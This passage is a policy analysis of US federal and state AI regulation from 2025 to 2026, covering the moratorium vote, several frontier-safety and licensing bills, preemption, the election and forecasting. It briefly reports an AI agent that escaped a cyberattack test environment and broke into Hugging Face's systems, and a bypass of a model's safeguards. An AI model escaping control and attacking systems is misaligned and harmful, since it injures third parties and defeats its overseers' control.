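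Four Republican senators openly opposed the provision. With the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, they made 51, just enough to remove it. One was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cruz negotiated a compromise with her that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. The exempted laws still could not place an undue burden on AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned that this test might lead to a lot of litigation and a different patchwork of state rules, Andrews reported.

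Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after striking it. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her as saying the deal could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not object to preemption in principle, but wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy first. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the provision. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

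The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to strike his own provision after the deal collapsed, and blamed "outside interests" for its defeat. The actual opposition was probably close to the 51 votes that Blackburn and Cantwell already had.

### Fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption argue mainly that complying with many different state laws is expensive. Frazier and Thierer pointed out that the New York and Illinois frontier bills alone would require separate reports and regular outside audits, a cost that falls hardest on small laboratories. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the data-centre company CoreWeave, told Cruz's committee that an expensive investment could become "trapped" in a state whose rules prevented its full use. Some state officials agreed. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, warned of a patchwork of state laws when he signed Colorado's own, and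 he later supported the moratorium.

The numbers quoted in this debate are weak evidence. The 781 bills OpenAI cited were proposals, and most bills die in state legislatures, as in Congress. The frontier laws also resemble one another. New York's governor negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. Start-ups have little to fear from these laws, since California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The argument for overriding state laws is stronger against laws like Colorado's original one, which could apply to a small firm selling the same hiring tool in twenty states.

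Some supporters also saw a moratorium as a way to make Congress act. A commentary from the think tank AEI argued that federal lawmakers can treat state activity as proof that the system works and avoid difficult decisions. But a moratorium would also have given companies most of what they wanted before any bargaining began, leaving them less reason to accept federal duties. A bipartisan group of state legislators told Andrews that state innovation is "often the spark" for federal leadership.

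Civil rights groups worried about what protections would remain during the moratorium. Frazier and Thierer answered that ordinary discrimination and consumer-protection law would still apply to AI. That is true, but a rejected job applicant can't easily sue over an algorithm she doesn't know about, and the moratorium would have suspended AI-specific rules such as a duty to tell her about it.

### The race with China

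OpenAI argued in its submission that state laws help China directly, because American companies must obey them while states would find them harder to enforce against Chinese developers. Lummis put the American lead at only about six months, and if she was right, even a short delay could seriously erode it. Cruz cited Europe as a warning, saying that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger.

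Cruz's comparison is weak evidence about AI rules. He credited the gap to the technology industry and to shale oil and gas, and most of the gap opened long before Europe regulated AI. China is also a poor example of a country that lets developers release whatever they like, because since 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government.

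The witnesses spent much of the hearing on other obstacles. Asked to name in five words what they needed from the government, Smith began with "More electricians" and Altman with "Allow supply chain". Smith later said Microsoft's slowest permit was a federal one for building near wetlands, which often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine. He expected the winner to be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, which depends partly on trust.

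The China argument is much stronger against licensing than against the state laws Congress was trying to override. A licence could delay a finished model's release for months, whereas publishing a safety framework takes staff time but doesn't have to delay the release.

### Two bills in September 2025

On 10 September 2025, after the moratorium failed, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750), which would let companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations. For example, a company could seek an exemption from a regulation that requires a person to check every result it wants to leave to an AI system. It would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explaining the benefits, the risks and how it would limit those risks. The agency that enforces the regulation would have 90 days to decide, though the White House office could overrule a refusal. A waiver would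 last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

The waivers would be most useful in heavily regulated fields such as medicine or aviation. A frontier developer would have few federal AI rules to seek waivers from. Cruz had told the May hearing that his bill would also "prevent needless state overregulation", but the text did not override state law. Congress has not passed the bill.

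Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead proposed federal testing of AI systems on 29 September, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The department would look for signs that a system could escape human control, deceive its operators or help an adversary build weapons, and would try to defeat the system's safeguards as a skilled attacker would.

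Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The duty would begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. Nobody could release a covered system, open-source or not, without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

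S. 2938 would not create a licence, because the department would have no power to fail a model. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer introduced at the start, took part and supplied everything the testers requested, it could release its model on 1 March even if their report was alarming. In practice the difference from a licence might be smaller, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define participation. The department could therefore claim that a developer whose tests are unfinished has not yet complied. *Review* (2025), from the security-regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" and noted that it provides no new money. The senators who proposed licences in 2023 were now asking for evidence first, and their bill would require the department to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight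 that covers licensing requirements.

The bill went to Cruz's committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors, Blumenthal and a Tennessee Republican, and no further action by June 2026.

### The defence bill and the December order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence authorisation bill, with Trump's public support. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories objected, as did Republicans including Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on using the defence bill and said he would look for another way to pass preemption.

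Trump then announced a "ONE RULE" executive order to preempt state AI laws. In response, the National Law Review cited a March footnote in which OpenAI, the company most eager for preemption, had acknowledged that only Congress could provide it. Trump signed the order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funds from states that had them. It also asked two independent agencies to consider federal standards that might displace state rules.

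These measures could put pressure on states but could not repeal their laws. The task force would have to persuade judges that a state law conflicted with existing federal law or placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. The second claim is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though nearly all the farms were elsewhere. About a week after Trump signed his order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

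The order also instructed Sacks and Kratsios to write a legislative recommendation, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models, but to leave them their general powers to protect children and punish fraud. It also advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The recommendation contained objectives but no bill, so Congress still had to write the federal rules that would replace the state ones.

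### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them as sponsors. The group sought comments on the draft before introducing a bill.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Trahan's office said it would displace California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on labelling AI content. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would keep the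 power to enforce the new standards.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, which are similar to California's thresholds. The framework would also have to cover theft of model weights and the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, whereas that amount is the minimum under S. 2938. Developers would not need approval to release a model.

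Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft "takes the current floor" in state law and makes it a federal ceiling. This is a real risk, because if a new danger appeared in the second year, a state could not respond with a rule on how companies build models, and Congress might not respond at all. The three-year limit makes the risk far less serious than under the 2025 moratorium, and the draft would extend California's main protections to the whole country. Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on whether Congress renews the preemption when it expires, as companies would press it to do.

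The Democrats split the day the draft came out. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, was already planning a bill to give the government a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies.

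Republican leaders did not back the draft either. Scalise favoured preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie, chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte for an AI bill. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, followed that summer. Lieu had less reason to compromise on the June text because he expected his party to win the House in November. He said his commission would give the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, its own framework by the end of the year.

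## July to December 2026: new safety bills, the election and the forecasts

In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and they escaped the test environment, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Supporters of licensing, who in 2023 had argued mostly from harms that had not yet happened, could now cite a frontier model that had escaped its developer's control.

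A month before the attack, the Commerce Department had shown that it could stop a model without a new law by placing export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user until the department lifted the controls later in June.

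By September, several heads of large AI companies wanted more government oversight, which Trump did not want. The Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) named Amodei, Altman and Musk among the technology leaders at odds with him. At the United Nations that month, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

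However, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They say that one bill, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether Congress should write such controls into law, with standards that would also bind the president.

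### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of Congress

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework covering the most capable systems on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Altman's call for more oversight in September is consistent with his rejection of prior approval in 2025, since a company can face tests and audits without having to wait for permission.

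Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it to lawmakers, and *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October. The draft would limit government action against advanced models to cases of imminent, catastrophic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics accused the company of letting technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

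That last point is plausible after the export controls of June. A statute that lists the only grounds on which the government may act can take away powers the government already has. But the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has the same feature. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and its definition of such a risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Any objection to a numerical threshold in Anthropic's draft therefore applies to the FRONTIER Act too.

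### Five proposals compared

The proposals in the table would all let the federal government stop some AI systems, but they differ in when it could act and what would happen to state law.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who decides on release | Strongest federal power | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for the largest | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Suspend development, release or internal use | Ceiling on frontier safety rules in the July text; Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in force | Introduced 23 July 2026 and sent to committee; revised later in the year |
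| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies and models that a federal cybersecurity agency would specify | The developer, until Homeland Security intervenes | Order a shutdown in an emergency | Roll Call mentions none | Introduced 23 July 2026; not passed |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Developers of the most advanced models | The developer, unless the government blocks the release | Block a release, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws | In negotiation on 14 September 2026, with no published text |
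| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | The developer, unless the government uses its emergency authority | Stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Federal floor | Outline 19 November 2026; discussion draft by 4 December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Anyone developing advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban superintelligence and refuse approval to other advanced systems | Not in the sponsors' summary | Unveiled 23 September 2026; not passed |

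The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed text of the five and sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when releasing it, and would tell a new Commerce Department official about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety practices continuously.

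Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer introduced at the start, is in the top tier and its assessor concludes in February that the new model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The assessor has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Larkfield can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

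If nobody finds an imminent risk, Larkfield releases the model. Its assessor judges whether the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that standard to justify a considerable danger. Brad Carson's group, ARI, complained that the bill leaves this judgement to developers with a strong incentive to release, but credited the sponsors with including a mechanism to halt deployment.

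The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also has a weakness in its computing threshold, which the new official can raise by regulation but not lower. If more efficient training brought dangerous models below the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to them.

The other main complaint was about preemption of state law. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed this preemption at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It was narrower than the preemption in the June draft but, as ARI pointed out, it had no end date, while the June draft's did. Trahan's revised version does not preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, who call the change across the new bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically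 acceptable".

The bill may lose some Republican support because of the shift to a federal floor. Its Republican sponsors presented it in July as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and a floor would not prevent one. Some Republicans prefer a floor, though. Celeste Maloy of Utah is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act with the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and has praised it for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their outline combines safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks with civil penalties.

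The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is much simpler. Developers would have to be able to shut a model down. They would pay up to $2 million a day if they could not, and up to $20 million a day if they ignored a shutdown order. The bill responds directly to the kind of failure that hit Hugging Face, but it would do little about copies of a model that someone has already stolen or published.

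### Which of them is a licensing regime?

Of the five bills, only the one by Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar would clearly create a licensing regime. Companies would submit their plans to the new department before developing an advanced system and would need its final approval before releasing one. If the department did nothing, the company could not proceed. No one could develop advanced AI until the department existed and had written its rules. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the secretary would also have complete access to the companies' data centres and could change the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed.

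The bill would also permanently ban some systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. Read literally, the definition could cover models that companies already sell, depending on how broad a "broad range" has to be. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but people who could face 20 years in prison for violating it would go by its text.

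Several AI company employees, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". In September, the Associated Press gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

A second licensing bill appeared in the first week of December. The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would put the regulator in the Commerce Department instead of a new cabinet department, so it is more modest than the first bill and probably easier for other Democrats to support.

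The Senate draft is closer to a licensing regime than its Republican authorship might suggest. John Thune, the outgoing majority leader, and Ted Cruz were writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have.

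Those open points determine how close the draft is to licensing. If the government had a deadline to object, the draft would create an ordinary blocking power. If Larkfield instead had to wait for tests with no deadline, as it might under the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, the same power would in effect be a licence. A company can challenge a decision in federal court only after the government has made one, so Larkfield's lawyers would care more about the deadline than about the right to go to court.

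### The election and the Democratic leadership

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. In a letter of 19 November to the two candidates for party leader, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that the party could have "as many as 56 seats" in the Senate after victories in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked for a plan for AI regulation on the first day of the new Congress and suggested a select committee on AI with the power and resources to help the Senate keep up with the technology.

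The AI industry had committed large sums to the election. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass an AI law, one that would replace state rules.

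AI was also an issue in the leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer on 12 November and complained that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. His plan included mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors beyond human control. He also wanted a bipartisan joint committee on AI and a revived Office of Technology Assessment (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A spokesperson for Schumer promised "comprehensive legislation" and said Schumer had been working on it for months with the incoming committee chairs.

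Schumer won by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The 12 are not necessarily the senators who want strict AI rules. Lee (2026) reported in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* that Peter Welch said he voted for Van Hollen because Vermonters wanted change, and Ed Markey said the caucus needed a choice. The result matters more for how the Senate will handle AI bills. Schumer ran the 2023 forums, which ended in a roadmap and left the drafting to committees, and his promise to work through committee chairs sounds similar. A select committee would give the Senate a permanent body for AI, but the existing committees would still write the law unless the Senate gave the new one authority over bills.

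Pressure for strong measures is greater in the House, where Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wanted a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". Lieu accused Republicans of letting the industry operate unchecked.

### The votes a bill would need

With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the sixty-vote threshold, and one more for each seat below 56. How many Democratic senators there are is not clear from the leadership ballot, because it adds up to only 50 votes and ABC News could not establish whether some senators were absent or abstained. A pre-election tally of the leadership race that Giella quotes adds up to 56.

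The sponsors would need only four Republicans, but those four would have to accept the same position on state law as nearly the whole Democratic caucus. Thune and Cruz have negotiated over a power to block releases, and Hawley has sponsored a mandatory testing bill with Blumenthal. But the Thune–Cruz draft would override state AI laws, and Hawley was among the Republicans who objected when House leaders tried to put preemption in the defence bill. Terms that brought in Cruz might lose Hawley, along with some of the Democrats who now favour a federal floor.

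A veto would raise the requirement to two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, 56 Democratic senators would need 11 Republicans to override it. In the House, the smallest possible Democratic majority, 218 members, would need 72 Republicans, and one fewer for each additional Democratic seat. No AI bill that gives the government power over releases has shown that much support, so Trump has a great deal of influence over the text.

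He may not use it to stop every bill. His administration has already suspended two models and told developers to hire auditors, so a law that confirmed those powers might suit him better than one that transferred them to an independent regulator. But in March 2026 the White House advised Congress against creating a new federal body for AI, and the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

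### Public opinion and forecasts

Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Eighty percent said it should, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey predates the July attack and every bill in the table, so it is better evidence of a general attitude than of support for any of those bills.

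Even a recent poll with the same result would be weak evidence of how Congress will vote. People who favour "rules" have not chosen between an audit and a licence, or between federal rules that states can exceed and rules that they can't, and the privacy bills failed over choices of that kind. People also worry about many different effects of AI. Hickenlooper's letter mentions entry-level jobs, electricity bills and farmers' water supplies as well as catastrophic risk, and the Associated Press cited a poll that found growing concern about AI's effect on the environment. A member could address much of that concern by supporting a law on data centres, without voting on frontier models.

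Forecasts have a similar problem, because a probability means little without the rule for deciding whether the event has happened. Suppose that in 2027 Congress enacts the July version of the FRONTIER Act and nothing else. Four reasonable questions about "AI regulation" would then resolve as follows.

| Hypothetical forecasting question | Result if only the FRONTIER Act passes |
|---|---|
| Will Congress enact a law that sets safety duties for frontier developers? | Yes |
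| Will Congress enact a general AI law covering all sectors, as the EU did? | No |
| Will developers need federal permission to release a frontier model? | No |
| Will a federal law let the government suspend a frontier model? | Yes |

A question that doesn't define "comprehensive AI legislation" could be resolved either way, and forecasters who gave it 20 percent and 60 percent might agree about what Congress will do. The word "licensing" is also risky because the FRONTIER Act would license the outside assessors, and a careless judge might count that as a licensing regime.

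A forecast also depends on when its question closes. A question that closes on 31 December 2026 leaves the outgoing Congress under four weeks to finish a bill, while one that closes two years later covers almost the whole of the next Congress. The president can veto a bill, so a question about whether Congress passes one can resolve differently from a question about whether it becomes law. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. If the president signed it in December 2027, a question about whether those duties were in force by mid-2028 would resolve to no.
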